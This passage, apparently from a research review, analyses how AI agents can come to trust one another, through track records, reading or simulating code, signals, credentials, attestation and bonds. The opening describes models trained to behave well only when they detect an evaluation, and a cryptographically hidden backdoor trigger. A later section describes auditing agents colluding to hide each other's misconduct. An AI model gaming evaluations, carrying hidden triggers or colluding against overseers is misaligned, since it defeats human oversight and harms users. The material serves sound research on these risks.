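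The theorem depends mostly on its third assumption, which comes close to stating the conclusion. The theorem therefore matters only if real agents can satisfy the assumptions, and it is easy to build one that does. Standard fine-tuning on a modest number of examples can teach a small open-weight language model to give one answer when its instructions describe an evaluation and another when they describe normal use. A model built this way followed the rule without error on new questions, but its behaviour broke down when the instructions expressed the same meaning in different words. This shows that such agents can exist, but not that ordinary training produces them or that they would have harmful aims.

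*When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about safety testing: as long as a model can infer from an interaction that it is being tested, good behaviour cannot rule out a policy of behaving differently later. An agent with no such cue can't save its betrayal for the right moment. Test designers can try to remove the cues, but in a trade the size of the deal is the cue, and Alice can't hide from the company that $400,000 is at stake.

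Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how badly a tester can go wrong. Suppose an unsafe agent does as much harm as possible whenever it meets a trigger, which comes up once in 10,000 test questions but in every real use. The tester asks 1,000 questions and estimates the harm on a scale from 0 to 1. Whatever method the tester uses, the estimate will be off by at least 0.22 on average for a safe agent, an unsafe one, or both.

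An adversary can make a trigger harder to find than one that is merely rare. Srivastava describes an agent that misbehaves only when its input contains two numbers that fit together in a particular way, and only the holder of a secret key can produce such pairs. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no feasible amount of questioning would reveal the trigger. This holds only if testers cannot run the agent's internal check themselves, since running it would let them generate matching pairs. The company in Alice's story could keep such a key and send a matching pair once her account was large enough.

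### Inferring what an agent wants

The company's motives are also hard to infer from its conduct. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) treat behaviour as the result of a reward function, which scores outcomes by how much the agent wants them, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. They prove that any reward function fits any behaviour when paired with a suitable planner. Twenty kept promises therefore fit a company that wants to deal fairly and is good at it, a company that wants to rob Alice but reliably chooses the actions that least serve that aim, and a company that wants nothing and follows a script.

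Simplicity gives no reason to dismiss the last two explanations as far-fetched. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward function. Reversing both adds very little to the program, so the fair company and the hopeless thief are about equally simple. The script is among the simplest explanations of all. People do judge each other's motives, often in similar ways, and Armstrong and Mindermann infer that they must share assumptions about what others want and what mistakes they make, which observation alone can't supply.

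Their result holds even for an observer who already knows what the agent would do in every situation in its environment. But if Alice knew that much, she would know whether the company would betray her on the large deal, and its reasons would make no practical difference. Motives matter to her because they help her predict conduct she hasn't yet seen. For that purpose, assuming that the company is reasonably competent at getting what it wants excludes the hopeless thief, but not the mimic, which is very competent.

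### How much the sceptic has shown

An observer without full knowledge can still narrow the possibilities. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) studies which reward functions remain possible after unlimited data of a given kind. Several usually remain, but the ambiguity is harmless if they all lead to the same outcome in the task at hand. Alice doesn't need to tell a cooperative company from a mimic in her ordinary rounds, where both keep their promises, but she does need to for the large deal.

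Whether she should accept the large deal then depends on how common mimics are. If 60 per cent of companies are cooperative, the same 20 good rounds would justify accepting it as long as mimics made up less than about 3.7 per cent of the total. She can't learn this proportion from the company's own record in ordinary rounds, but the histories of similar companies that have already received large offers can help her estimate it. The sceptic's case is therefore strongest in a new market, where few agents have had a chance to betray anyone on a large scale.

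Perfect mimicry may also be difficult. Suppose that a mimic accidentally fails to cooperate in one ordinary round in 20, while a cooperative company never does. Twenty clean rounds then raise Alice's odds from 6 to 1 to nearly 17 to 1, just enough for the large deal. If the mimic slips only once in 1,000 rounds, she needs about 980 clean rounds for the same deal. A 95 per cent chance of seeing such a slip at least once requires about 3,000 observations, according to Srivastava, and a 99 per cent chance requires about 4,600. Slips this rare are useful to a truster with a very long record, which most trusters don't have.

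A mimic that waits to betray also gives up an immediate gain for a later one. An impatient mimic therefore betrays early, and its record exposes it. In the chain-store model, for example, a weak monopolist that earns 2 from each unchallenged market gives in to the first entrant if it values the next market at less than a third of the present one. Delay does little to expose a patient mimic in Alice's game, because the company earns 25 from every honest round while it waits.

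A mimic does no harm if it never gets a deal on which betrayal would be profitable. Kreps and colleagues describe a version of their game in which a player knows that its partner is only pretending, plays along, and profits from the cooperation until near the end. Alice can do the same if she keeps her deals small. If a selfish company expects ten more rounds, counting the current one, and the later deals are the usual size, it profits from betrayal only when the current deal is more than 1.8 times that size. Below that limit, Alice can deal with a mimic as safely as with a cooperative company, provided that the mimic expects as many rounds as she does. A company that plans to close next month will betray her over a much smaller deal.

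Finally, the sceptic's standard of proof would also disqualify other channels. An inspector also sees only a finite part of an agent, and instruments for reading its internals make mistakes. Srivastava considers a probe that detects whether a harmful trigger is active inside a model. If the probe is right 90 per cent of the time both when the trigger is active and when it isn't, about 15,400 observations of the agent in real use are enough to estimate its risk to within 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence. Alice needs much less evidence than that, because an inspection with a likelihood ratio of 3 would raise her odds from 6:1 to 18:1, enough to accept the large deal.

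## The view that agents should read or simulate each other

The company's agent has no record on the deal that worries Alice most, because that deal hasn't happened yet. But the agent is a program, so if Alice has its code, she can sometimes read it or run a copy on a simulated version of the deal before risking any money. A mimic that kept its promises in 20 ordinary rounds but planned to betray her on the large deal would be exposed, because its copy would betray her in the simulation.

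Alice's 20 good rounds left the probability that the company was cooperative at 6/7, too low for the large deal. Suppose she can first run an exact copy of the company's agent and accept the deal only if the copy cooperates. She then has a 6/7 chance of gaining $25,000 and otherwise loses nothing, which is worth about $21,400 on average before she pays for the test.

### Programs that read each other

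Game theorists began with the extreme case, in which two players each submit a program to act for them in a game, and each program receives the other's full source code before it chooses. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the idea of program equilibrium in 2004. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program while the other player's program stays the same.

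*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how agents can cooperate by reading each other's code, using a one-round prisoner's dilemma. Each player earns 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 3 and its victim loses 1. Ordinary players defect. But if each player submits a program to play for them, both can submit CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. Each player then earns 2. If one player switches to a different program, the other's CliqueBot defects and the player who switched earns at most 0. Neither player can gain by switching, so the two CliqueBots are a program equilibrium. They cooperate even though the game is played only once and neither player has a reputation to protect.

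CliqueBot is too fragile for practical use. If one player renames a variable or adds a blank line, the programs no longer match and both defect. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study DupocBot (short for "defect unless proof of cooperation"), which bases its choice on what its partner will do instead of how the partner's code is written. DupocBot searches every proof up to a chosen length for one showing that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

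DupocBot cooperates only if it finds a short proof that the other program will cooperate with it, so no program can exploit DupocBot as long as its proof system proves only true statements. It cooperates with a program that always cooperates, because the proof is short, and defects against one that always defects. It also defects against a program that would have cooperated but whose code is too complicated for a short proof. This gives programmers a reason to write agents that others can easily check.

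### Why two DupocBots cooperate

When DupocBot meets another DupocBot, both cooperate if the limit on proof length is large enough. This result is not obvious, because each will cooperate only if it can prove that the other will, which depends on what the other can prove about it, and so on. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members what would happen, about 95 per cent guessed that the searches would fail and both programs would defect.

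The explanation comes from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Reading the code shows that if a short enough proof that the two programs cooperate exists, both will find it and cooperate. The rest of the argument uses a sentence, L, that refers to itself: "If L can be proved, the two programs cooperate."

1. Suppose that L can be proved. Then the programs' proof system can also prove that L has a proof. Combining this with L itself gives a proof that the two programs cooperate.
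2. By the fact about the code, the programs find that proof and cooperate.
3. So if L can be proved, the two programs cooperate. This is exactly what L states, so steps 1 and 2 have proved L.
4. Since L has a proof, the two programs cooperate.

The argument is finite because it doesn't require tracing one program's search into the other's and back. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length guarantees that a proof of cooperation fits within DupocBot's limit if that limit is large enough.

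The same logic can also produce defection. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. This rule sounds friendlier than DupocBot's, but two CupodBots defect against each other. If a short proof that they both defect exists, each finds it and defects, and by the same theorem it follows that they do defect. When CupodBot meets DupocBot, CupodBot cooperates and DupocBot defects. Critch and colleagues had conjectured this last result, and Duclaux and colleagues gave a computer-checked proof of it for a specific proof system in November 2026.

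Critch and colleagues also show that the argument works without certainty. If each program cooperates with probability *q* when it proves that the other will cooperate with probability at least *q*, both cooperate at least 2*q* − 1 of the time, or 90 per cent for *q* = 0.95. Search time is a bigger obstacle, because checking every possible proof takes exponentially longer as the limit grows. Two programs that try the known proof first would finish almost at once, but only if their designers had planned for such a meeting.

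### Reading without proofs

Early attempts to make programs analyse each other went badly. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code, but the top three entries ignored it and played at random.

Language models can now read code without proving anything about it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names, and 84 per cent when they replaced every name in the code with a random string. Models did worse on strategies that made random choices.

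If a reader that is right 88 per cent of the time were equally accurate on cooperative and uncooperative programs, its verdict of "cooperative" would have a likelihood ratio of 0.88/0.12, or about 7. Alice needs a ratio of only about 2.7 for her large deal. But these strategies came from a research library, whereas a mimic's author would want readers to misjudge its code. In another experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents to mislead their opponents through the code they submitted. These agents tried feints but did not score much better than their opponents. All the agents ran on the same model, Kimi K2, so the result is little guide to how a skilled deceiver would do against a weaker reader.

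Glass's own experiment replaced code with short documents in plain language. Each described how an agent would decide whether to split a sum of money equally with another agent or keep it all. A language model read both agents' documents and made the decision. The most successful of the nine strategies was Mirror, which shared with exactly those agents that would share with it. The strategy that always shared came eighth, and the one that never shared came last. With a sum of 60, an agent lost about as much from being refused one share as from sharing with five others. An agent can therefore lose more by being misread than by misreading another.

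### Paying to simulate before trusting

A truster can avoid the difficulties of analysing code by running it and observing what it does. Kovařík and colleagues return to the one-round game in which Alice can gain $25,000 or lose $100,000, and let her pay a programmer $7,000 to simulate the company's assistant. She can walk away, trust the assistant blindly, or simulate it and trust it only if the simulation cooperates. They assume that the simulation is perfectly accurate and that the assistant can't react to being simulated.

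If Alice always simulated, the company would always cooperate. But then she would be wasting $7,000 each time, so she would be tempted to trust blindly, and the company would be tempted to betray her. The game settles where neither side can gain by changing how often it does each thing. Let *d* be the probability that the company instructs the assistant to betray her. In thousands of dollars, Alice earns on average:

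- blind trust: 25 × (1 − *d*) − 100 × *d*
- simulation: 25 × (1 − *d*) − 7

The two are equal when 100 × *d* = 7, so the company betrays her 7 per cent of the time. At that rate, Alice has no reason to prefer one over the other, as the table shows.

| Alice's choice | Company cooperates (93%) | Company betrays (7%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts blindly | 25 | −100 | 16.25 |
| Simulates first | 18 | −7 | 16.25 |
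| Walks away | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The company earns $25,000 whenever it cooperates. If it betrays Alice, it earns $150,000 when she trusts it blindly and nothing when she simulates it. Cooperating and betraying are equally good for the company if she trusts blindly one time in six, since $150,000/6 is $25,000, so she simulates the other five times. On average, Alice gains $16,250 and the company $25,000, whereas both would get nothing without simulation. She loses her savings only when the company betrays her and she hasn't simulated it, which happens in about 1.2 per cent of games.

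Making simulation cheaper reduces betrayal but doesn't change how often Alice simulates. If it cost $1,000, the company would betray her only 1 per cent of the time and her average gain would rise to $23,750, but she would still simulate five times in six, because that proportion depends only on the company's payoffs. If she simulated more often, the company would stop betraying her, and she would again have no reason to pay for simulation. If the company could gain 1,500 from betrayal instead of 150, Alice would simulate more often, 59 times in 60, but the rate of betrayal would stay at 7 per cent.

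The scheme fails if simulation costs more than $20,000. At that price the company would betray her 20 per cent of the time, which puts its probability of cooperating at her threshold of 0.8 and leaves her with no gain. Even cheap simulation doesn't guarantee cooperation. If Alice expects the company to cooperate less than 28 per cent of the time, paying $7,000 to simulate it isn't worthwhile, so she walks away. The company then has no reason to change its behaviour, and the situation persists.

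### When the other agent can randomise

An agent might base its decision on a random number that Alice can't predict. Simulation would then show her how likely the agent is to cooperate, but not what it will do this time. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) proves that this kind of simulation is useless in the simple trust game.

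With Alice's figures, once she has paid for the simulation, she will trust any program that cooperates more than 80 per cent of the time. The company can therefore submit one that cooperates only slightly more often than that. The company then collects 150 about one time in five, which raises its average earnings from 25 to nearly 50. Alice gains almost nothing from trusting such a program, so she can't recover the $7,000. She therefore doesn't simulate. Since the company is then free to betray her, she walks away, as she did in the original game.

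Simulation becomes useful again if Alice can choose, without the agent knowing, to trust it with less. In an example from Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, full trust earns Alice and the company 20 each if the agent cooperates, but Alice loses 100 if it betrays her. With partial trust, they gain 10 each or she loses 25. If the agent cooperates less than about 88 per cent of the time and Alice has simulated it, she will switch to partial trust, which earns the company less. The company therefore usually submits a program that cooperates about 88 per cent of the time, and occasionally one that always betrays. When simulating the agent reduces Alice's payoff by 2, both sides profit.

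Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues prove that this kind of simulation can make both sides better off only in games where the simulated agent doesn't see the truster's choice before it acts. An agent that can see how much money is in the account can be honest with small sums and less honest with large ones.

### Seeing only part of a program

An agent rarely has full access to another agent's program. It may know only which company made the other agent, or which model it runs on. Partial transparency is a setting in which an agent learns some things, but not everything, about another agent's program. In Duclaux and colleagues' model, each program receives a probability for every program that the other player might have submitted. It cooperates if the programs it would cooperate with have a high enough total probability. The total it requires depends on its level of caution, which works much like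 Alice's threshold.

The simulations tested eight programs, including DupocBot and programs that always cooperate or always defect, in populations where the programs that earned more became more common. Transparency ranged from 0, where a program receives no information about its partner, to 1, where it can identify its partner exactly. When caution was 0.8 and the signals reflected how programs behave, cooperation appeared suddenly. At a transparency of 0.47, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 0.48, full cooperation became possible in equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it.

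Less cautious programs needed less information. With caution at 0.5, the switch came at a transparency of 0.14, while programs that required certainty needed full transparency. The exact figures depend on the choice of programs and on an assumption about two pairings whose outcomes are tied to an unsolved problem in logic. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but full cooperation no longer began at a single point.

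Duclaux and colleagues prove that reading another player's program leaves the possible outcomes the same as in the ordinary game if each player can change what its program does without changing what the other sees. They give black-box testing as an example, since an agent can behave differently on any input that wasn't tested. Knowing which model the company's assistant uses is equally unhelpful if the company can tell that model to do anything.

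### Similarity as a clue

An agent that can't read its counterpart may still know how similar they are. If they make decisions in nearly the same way, each can use its own choice to predict the other's. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) analyses agents that observe only a single number, which measures how much their policies differ.

In one example, two players each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each player submits a threshold, and its agent cooperates if the difference it observes is no greater than that threshold. The observed difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1. If both players choose a threshold of 1, both agents always cooperate. If one player lowers its threshold to 0.9, its agent defects 20 per cent of the time, but the gap also makes the other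 agent defect 10 per cent of the time. The average payoff of the player who lowered the threshold therefore falls from 3 to 2.9.

A single number that measures how different agents are can support every cooperative outcome that full transparency can, if the measure is suitable. It has to be credible and reflect how the agents will decide in the game at hand. Agents that started with random policies and only learned to respond to each other usually ended up defecting. They reached partial cooperation only after training that taught them to cooperate with copies of themselves.

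Current language models respond to similarity, though not always sensibly. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar they were to their partner in a one-round prisoner's dilemma. Six always defected at 0 per cent similarity and always cooperated at 100 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, usually because it treated its partner's choice as independent of its own. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 per cent of the time at 80 per cent similarity, but never at the highest levels. Philosophers disagree about whether to cooperate with a similar agent. Evidential decision theory counts your choice as evidence about what the other agent will do, whereas causal decision theory recommends defecting because your choice doesn't cause the other agent's.

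Kundu and colleagues then told five of the models where the score came from. Three of them, including Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, did not treat a score based on dice rolls or coin tosses as meaningless. A mimic could therefore win some agents' cooperation by presenting a fabricated score.

A genuine similarity score can also mislead. Two agents are exact copies only if they have the same model and the same instructions, and the company's assistant may share a model with Alice's agent but have instructions to rob her. A high score is also evidence only that the partner would behave as the agent itself would, so for an agent that would take the $150,000 in the company's place, a high score is a reason to distrust the partner.

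### When the copy differs from the agent

Reading and simulation both depend on having the right program. Kovařík and colleagues point out that the company could give Alice fake source code, or change the program after she has tested it. An attestation could help show that the program she tested is the one now running. Even then, she would miss a secret trigger like the one Srivastava describes, because she can copy the assistant but not a message the company hasn't sent yet.

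The agent may also notice that it is in a simulation. To fool a capable agent, a simulated deal would need a convincing bank account, realistic messages and perhaps a plausible history. Kovařík and colleagues expect agents to become harder to fool as they grow more capable and their situations grow more complicated. If the agent can tell that it is being simulated, the simulation provides no more evidence than any other test that the agent recognises.

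An imperfect simulation may still be good enough. For the large deal, Alice needs to raise her odds from 6 to 1 to 16 to 1. If cooperative companies always pass, a pass is enough as long as at most three in eight mimics also pass. But that proportion won't stay fixed if the test is easy to cheat, and once every mimic has learned to pass, a pass gives her no evidence. If the program is a neural network, reading it instead is also difficult, because most of it consists of learned numbers that are hard to interpret.

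### When openness does harm

Even accurate simulation can leave both sides worse off. In an example from Kovařík and colleagues, one player invites another to join a business that would earn each of them 100. The second player then protects the profits with a four-letter password. A wrong guess among the 456,976 possibilities sends the first player to jail, so the money is safe without simulation. If simulation takes little effort, the first player could learn the password and steal the profits. The second player foresees this and turns down the partnership, so neither earns the 100. Unpredictable randomness ruined the simple trust game, but it helps here because a simulation can't reveal a password that the agent will choose at random.

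Being able to simulate another agent can even hurt the simulator. Kovařík and colleagues describe a game in which the simulator would normally earn 2 and the other player 1. If the other player knows that the simulator will see its choice in advance, it can commit to a different move. The simulator's best response then earns the simulator 1 and the other player 2. In purely competitive games, simulation can only help the simulator at the other side's expense. A company might therefore be glad to prove that its agent won't steal, but refuse to reveal the lowest price the agent would accept. The agent's code may also contain trade secrets.

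Agents that understand each other may also cooperate against everyone else. Duclaux and colleagues mainly worry about arrangements in which one AI agent checks or challenges another on behalf of people. If both agents would rather stay silent about each other's misconduct, but each is tempted to report the other, they are in a prisoner's dilemma where "cooperation" means collusion. Collusion would then be what jumps at a transparency of 0.48. Kundu and colleagues similarly worry that agents that know they are alike might work together against their users. Anyone who sets one agent to audit another therefore has a reason to limit what the two can learn about each other, whereas Alice wants to learn as much as she can about the company's assistant.

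## The view that credentials, costly signs and stakes should carry the weight

The company may refuse to let Alice copy its program, or give her code that she can't understand. Human traders can't read each other's minds either, so they look for signs of good character, ask for credentials and demand deposits. Some researchers think agents should rely mainly on the same things, because a mimic may lack the resources to give the right sign, and a large enough deposit removes its reason to cheat.

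### Signs that a mimic can't afford

Nobody can see honesty or patience directly. The economist Michael Bacharach and the sociologist Diego Gambetta called such hidden properties *krypta*, and the visible signs of them, such as a diploma or a company logo, *manifesta*. *Trust and the Performative Construction of Markets* (Beckert, 2005) explains that someone who lacks the hidden property can display the sign on purpose. A truster looking for an honest partner must therefore also judge whether the signs of honesty are genuine.

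Bacharach and Gambetta's answer builds on the economist Michael Spence's work on hiring. A diploma helps an employer pick out good workers only if good workers find it easier to earn than bad ones do. In the same way, a sign separates cooperative agents from mimics when two conditions hold:

- A cooperative agent gains more from winning trust than the sign costs it.
- A mimic gains less from winning trust than the sign costs it.

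These conditions are hard to meet in Alice's one-round game, where her trust is worth $25,000 to a cooperative company and $150,000 to a mimic. Suppose a registry sells a badge to anyone at a fixed price. Both kinds of company would buy it below $25,000, and neither would above $150,000. Between those prices, only mimics would buy it, so the badge would be evidence against its owner. Beckert raises a similar objection, which he traces to the economist Partha Dasgupta, that a dishonest party may be willing to spend more on looking trustworthy than an honest one.

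A sign can still work if it costs a mimic more. An audit might cost an honest company $5,000 in fees, while a company with something to hide would have to forge years of accounts. A sign can also work if the honest company gains more from being trusted because it plans to stay in business. Przepiorka and Diekmann analyse this second case in *Temporal Embeddedness and Signals of Trustworthiness*. Steady cooperation over an average of ten rounds is worth 250 to Alice's company, and immediate betrayal is worth 150, so a badge priced at 200 is worth buying only for a company that plans to stay.

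A patient mimic also plans to stay. It would buy the badge too, because it can expect to earn at least as much from Alice as an honest company can, plus whatever it steals when a big enough deal comes along. So although a costly badge of this kind is good evidence of patience, it is poor evidence of cooperativeness.

Przepiorka and Diekmann also tested their model on people. In the main experiment, 172 students and university employees in Oxford played trust games for money. Some trustees could play only one game with each truster, while others could play three on average if all went well. Before each interaction, a trustee could buy the truster a card for 0 to 20 units. Only the long-term trustees could profit from paying more than 15.

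Long-term trustees spent more on the cards, and trusters trusted more often when they received an expensive one. They were right to, since long-term trustees honoured trust 82 to 93 per cent of the time and short-term ones only 33 to 41 per cent. But the cards didn't raise the overall level of trust. When half of the trustees were long-term, trust fell because trusters became suspicious of anyone who sent a cheap card. With cards, trusters earned about 0.5 to 1.2 units more on average, while trustees earned 3.2 to 6.2 less. Demanding costly signs may waste more than it saves where most strangers are already honest.

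### When the way of choosing is a sign

Generosity can also be a sign of cooperativeness. The review *(Mis)perceiving cooperativeness* reports that people trust charity donors more, and that donors are often more cooperative in later games. *Cooperating to show that you care* models costly help as a signal sent before a trust game. In the model's honest equilibrium, the players who help are exactly those who would repay trust rather than betray it.

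Whether someone knew their generosity would count also affects how much others trust them. In *Natural and Strategic Generosity as Signals of Trustworthiness*, Gambetta and Przepiorka (2014) had people choose between a generous and a mean way of splitting money with someone who had no say. Some knew beforehand that a trust game would follow and that their choice might count in it. Others found out only afterwards. Trusters were less willing to trust generous people when the generosity might have been strategic or the trustee might have lied about it. Mean participants who had the chance to lie about their choice did so, and then betrayed the truster.

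A person might also agree to help before finding out how much they will have to give up. This is risky for someone who would help only if the sacrifice were small, but adds no risk for someone who would help anyway, so it can distinguish the two kinds of people.

An AI agent can fake this behaviour more easily than a person can, because it can work out what it would give up by cooperating in a fraction of a second and then report that it never looked. The sign is only credible if the truster controls when the agent gets the information. For example, Alice could ask the company to accept her terms before she tells it how much money is in her account.

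### How much mimicry to expect

Most signs can be faked with some effort, so an agent deciding whether to trust another has to choose how carefully to check them. *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry*, by the political scientist Fearon (2013), models how checking and faking affect each other. More agents fake when nobody checks, because they benefit from it. When everyone checks, few agents fake, so there seems little reason to keep checking.

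Suppose Alice deals with companies that display a certificate, and she can pay 5 to investigate whether it is genuine. An investigation exposes four forgeries in five and never condemns a genuine certificate. A forger that she misses costs her 100. Investigating is worthwhile if the proportion of forgers among certificate holders is above this level:

cost of checking ÷ (loss from a missed mimic × chance that a check catches one) = 5 ÷ (100 × 0.8) = 6.25 per cent.

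When trusters check some certificates but not all, the proportion of forgers settles at this level. Trusters check more when the proportion rises above it, which makes some forgers give up, and check less when it falls below, which makes forgery more attractive.

The forger's gain doesn't appear in the formula and affects only how often trusters check. If a successful forger gains 150, one that gets caught pays a fine of 50, and the forger with the least to gain spends 30 on the forgery, trusters check 75 per cent of certificates. Doubling the gain to 300 would raise that to about 96 per cent, but forgers would still make up 6.25 per cent of certificate holders. For the same reason, the company's rate of betrayal stayed at 7 per cent when Alice could pay to simulate it, however much the company stood to gain.

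A larger loss for the truster reduces forgery. If a missed forger cost Alice 200, the proportion would fall to about 3 per cent. Fearon finds that mimicry can become rarer as the stakes rise, but only up to a point. If a successful forgery brought in 1,500, a forger under investigation would still gain 260 on average, after allowing for the fine and its one-in-five chance of surviving. Many forgers would then try even if they were certain that someone would check. If potential forgers are very rare or checking is very expensive, nobody checks and every forger gets through.

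Fearon also shows that a truster that would otherwise check some of the time does better if it can commit to checking every time. In the original example, a forger certain to face investigation would expect to lose 10 even before paying for the forgery, so none would try. Alice's average cost from forgery and checking would fall from $6,250 per deal to $5,000, the cost of the check. She needs a commitment because, once the forgers had gone, she would be tempted to stop checking and save that money too. A liquor store commits itself by posting a sign that reads "We Check Everyone", and an agent's operator could write the rule into its code.

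The model assumes that trusters know how good they are at spotting mimics. Fearon considers this a strong assumption because a successful mimic usually leaves no trace, and suspects that people overestimate their skill. Alice would notice that her savings were gone, but the company could still blame a malfunction.

### Six bases of trust between agents

A certifier can investigate an agent once and issue a credential that any other agents can verify, so they don't each have to investigate it themselves. Credentials are one of the six bases of trust that Hu and Rong identify in agent protocols. The table shows what each basis can do, following their analysis.

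| Basis | What it establishes | What it leaves open | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief (a signed credential) | an issuer vouches for the agent's identity, skill or compliance | how the agent behaves now, or in other kinds of work | the issuer is careless or corrupt, or withdraws the credential too late |
| Claim (a self-description) | what the agent says it can do | whether any of it is true | the agent lies, or its language model invents skills |
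| Proof (cryptographic evidence) | a particular computation ran, or a record is genuine | whether the computation was a good one to run | the hardware has flaws, or the agent proves only its favourable actions |
| Stake (a deposit) | the agent has something to lose | whether cheating would still pay | nobody detects the breach, or one owner spreads the risk over many identities |
| Reputation (others' feedback) | how past clients rated the agent | what it will do when its incentives change | clients collude, or the agent discards a bad name and starts again |
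| Constraint (limits on action) | a ceiling on the harm the agent can do | what it will do within the limits | the agent escapes its confinement or misuses a function it may use |

Credentials are most useful at a first meeting, when there is no record to consult. They can also show what category an agent belongs to. *From Manifesta to Krypta* (Falcone, Piunti and colleagues, 2011) models software agents that judge unknown partners by category, using a medical setting where categories are evidence of both skill and disposition. This method works only as well as the category predicts the behaviour in question. The small firm would learn little from a certificate in data cleaning about whether a stranger will sell its customers' details, and a certificate from January may not apply to an agent whose model changed in March. Hu and Rong recommend short-lived credentials from several issuers,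 each bound to the agent's own cryptographic key so that nobody else can present it.

Knowing who operates an agent gives a victim someone to pursue and makes a bad record harder to escape, though it doesn't make the agent trustworthy. ERC-8004 issues identities that help in both ways. The protocol also has a registry where third parties can validate an agent's work, for example by running the task again. These checks are optional, so they protect only clients that insist on them.

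The A2A protocol relies largely on self-description and on limits that each organisation sets for itself, which suits companies that already know each other. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), from Google, PayPal and others, uses signed mandates, which record what a user has authorised an agent to buy, any spending limit, and whether a person was present. A shop can then verify that the user approved the purchase, but not that the agent reasoned sensibly about what to buy.

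Hu and Rong conclude that no single basis for trust is enough, and that the requirements should rise with the possible harm. For public queries, they would accept self-descriptions and whatever credentials an agent has. Small reversible payments would need signed records and a small deposit. Anything with serious consequences would need strong proof for each transaction and a stake that matches the worst possible loss, and life-critical work would also need human oversight. Their recommendations come from analyzing how the protocols work, and they don't test whether agents that follow them are betrayed less often.

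### What an attestation shows

Even after Alice tests a program in simulation, the company could switch to a different one. An attestation, which is a form of proof, could solve this problem. One common method uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a processor. When a program loads, the hardware computes a fingerprint of it, a number that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the program. The hardware then signs the fingerprint with a secret key that the program's operator can't read. Alice verifies the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the program she tested.

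If the two match, she knows which program is running but not how it will behave. As Hu and Rong write, "proofs guarantee integrity, not alignment", and an agent can correctly prove that it carried out a harmful policy. A mimic can obtain a valid attestation of its own program as easily as a cooperative agent can, so the attestation alone has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

Attestation is useful because it lets Alice link other evidence to the agent she is dealing with. Suppose an auditor has examined a program and published its fingerprint with the results. Any company could claim to run that program, but attestation lets Alice check the claim and so rely on the auditor's findings. She can use the results of her own simulation in the same way. Attestation does not strengthen a weak audit or a simulation that the agent could recognise.

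She also needs to know what the fingerprint covers. A fingerprint of the model alone would be the same for an honest assistant and one instructed to rob her. Even if it covers the instructions as well, the company could send new ones later unless the attested program rejects them.

### How large a stake must be

A stake works differently from a sign, because it can make even a selfish agent behave well. In Alice's one-round game, the company earns 25 if it cooperates and 150 if it betrays her, so betrayal brings it an extra 125. Suppose it first deposits a bond with a neutral party. If it betrays her, it keeps the 150 but forfeits the bond with probability *q*, the chance that someone detects and proves the betrayal. Cooperation then pays better if

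25 > 150 − *q* × bond, which means that the bond must exceed 125 ÷ *q*.

| Chance of detecting a betrayal | Bond must exceed |
|---|---|
| 100% | $125,000 |
| 50% | $250,000 |
| 25% | $500,000 |
| 10% | $1,250,000 |

An honest company must also be able to afford the bond. If locking up money for the length of the deal costs 5 per cent of the sum, a bond of $500,000 costs $25,000, which is all the company would earn from cooperating. When the chance of detection is below one in four, deterring a thief takes a bond larger than $500,000, which would drive honest companies away as well. Hu and Rong warn that large stakes favour rich participants, who can raise the money more easily.

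Both sides benefit a good deal from a reliable judge, because wrongful penalties raise the required bond and can exceed what an honest company earns. If the judge detects half of all betrayals but also wrongly punishes an honest company one time in ten, the bond has to exceed 125 ÷ (0.5 − 0.1), or 312.5. An honest company would then lose about 31 on average to wrongful penalties, more than the 25 it earns. If the judge wrongly punished only one honest company in 100, the bond would have to exceed about 255, and wrongful penalties would cost the company less than 3 on average.

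The bond must also grow with the deal. If Alice entrusts the company with ten times her usual sum, betrayal brings it an extra $1.25 million, and if half of betrayals are detected, the bond must exceed $2.5 million. A bond that is just sufficient for ordinary deals gives an uncooperative company a reason to act cooperatively until a larger deal comes along. The same problem arises if the company uses one bond to back ten ordinary deals at once, since it could betray all ten clients and forfeit the bond only once. Alice therefore needs to know what else the bond secures.

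Hu and Rong suggest paying forfeited stakes to those who suffered the harm. For Alice, this would work like insurance. If half of all betrayals were proved and she recovered her full loss in each of those cases, her trust threshold would fall to two thirds.

### Contracts and mediators compared with reputation

The bond calculation assumes that the company understands its incentives and acts on them. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined whether language models do this. They told six models to maximise their own points in four games where each player is tempted to let the others down: the prisoner's dilemma, a trust game, a three-player game about contributing to a common fund, and the traveller's dilemma, in which each of two players gains by naming a slightly lower price than the other. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini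 3 Flash with and without reasoning.

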